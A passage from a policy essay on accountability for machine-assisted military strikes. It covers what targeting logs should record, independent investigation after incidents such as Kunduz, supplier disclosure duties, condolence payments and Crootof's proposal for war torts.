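Such a test is possible only if investigators can reconstruct what the analyst saw. A useful log would include the software version, the records behind the nomination and their dates, the score, and the screen as it appeared at the time. It would also include which files the analyst opened and for how long, who approved the attack, any later change to the target, the analyst's workload, and the name of the officer who set that workload. A log that contains only the approval would make it easier to blame the person who gave it for failures elsewhere in the system.

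Armed forces have reason to guard these records, which could reveal sources and weaknesses to an enemy. They can limit access to investigators with security clearance and store copies where the unit under investigation cannot alter them. Even a perfect log can show only that a warning was on the screen for six seconds, not that the analyst understood it, so investigators still have to interview people.

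Governments have long endorsed accountability in principle. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed notes that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted it as a guiding principle, and argues for a mechanism to assign it. But the group's final report of September 2026 dropped traceability and explainability, which such a mechanism would need.

Armed forces usually investigate their own strikes first because they have the data and the witnesses, but they also have an interest in the result. After the strike on its hospital in Kunduz, Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body set up under Additional Protocol I. The United States and Afghanistan did not give the necessary consent. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the school strike at Minab raises the same concern about self-investigation.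 An inspector from outside the chain of command would be more credible, if given a legal right to the logs and a deadline for publishing the findings.

### Suppliers and compensation

Investigators will sometimes need help from the company that built the software. A contract can require the company to disclose known failures, keep every version it delivers, announce changes and answer investigators' questions. This fits the reasoning of Matthias and Sparrow, since a maker that describes a machine's limits honestly passes much of the responsibility to the buyer. US law also encourages disclosure, because courts generally protect a military contractor that built equipment to the government's specifications and warned the government of known dangers. This protection makes it difficult for victims to sue. Stop Killer Robots, presenting Human Rights Watch's report on accountability for autonomous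 weapons, adds that even a successful case might not deter future harm or give victims a sense of justice.

An army can compensate victims without a finding of guilt. After Kunduz, the US military made condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, without admitting legal liability. At that rate, the 14 deaths at the clinic would cost about $84,000, far less than a cruise missile, so the payments alone would give an army little reason to improve its records.

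Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposes in *War Torts* (2022) that states pay for civilian harm in war even when they have broken no law. Families would have to prove who caused the harm but not what anyone intended, which would suit machine-assisted strikes well. But states would have to agree to it, and a rich one might pay rather than change how it fights.

An armed force also has to learn from its investigations. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence collected lessons from past strikes and advised commands on how to prevent and respond to civilian harm. Congress gave it a basis in law in 2022, but the Pentagon moved to close it in 2025 under Pete Hegseth. Individual commands can still investigate their own strikes, but without a central office to compare the results, the military could miss that mistaken attacks in different commands had the same cause,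 such as old records.
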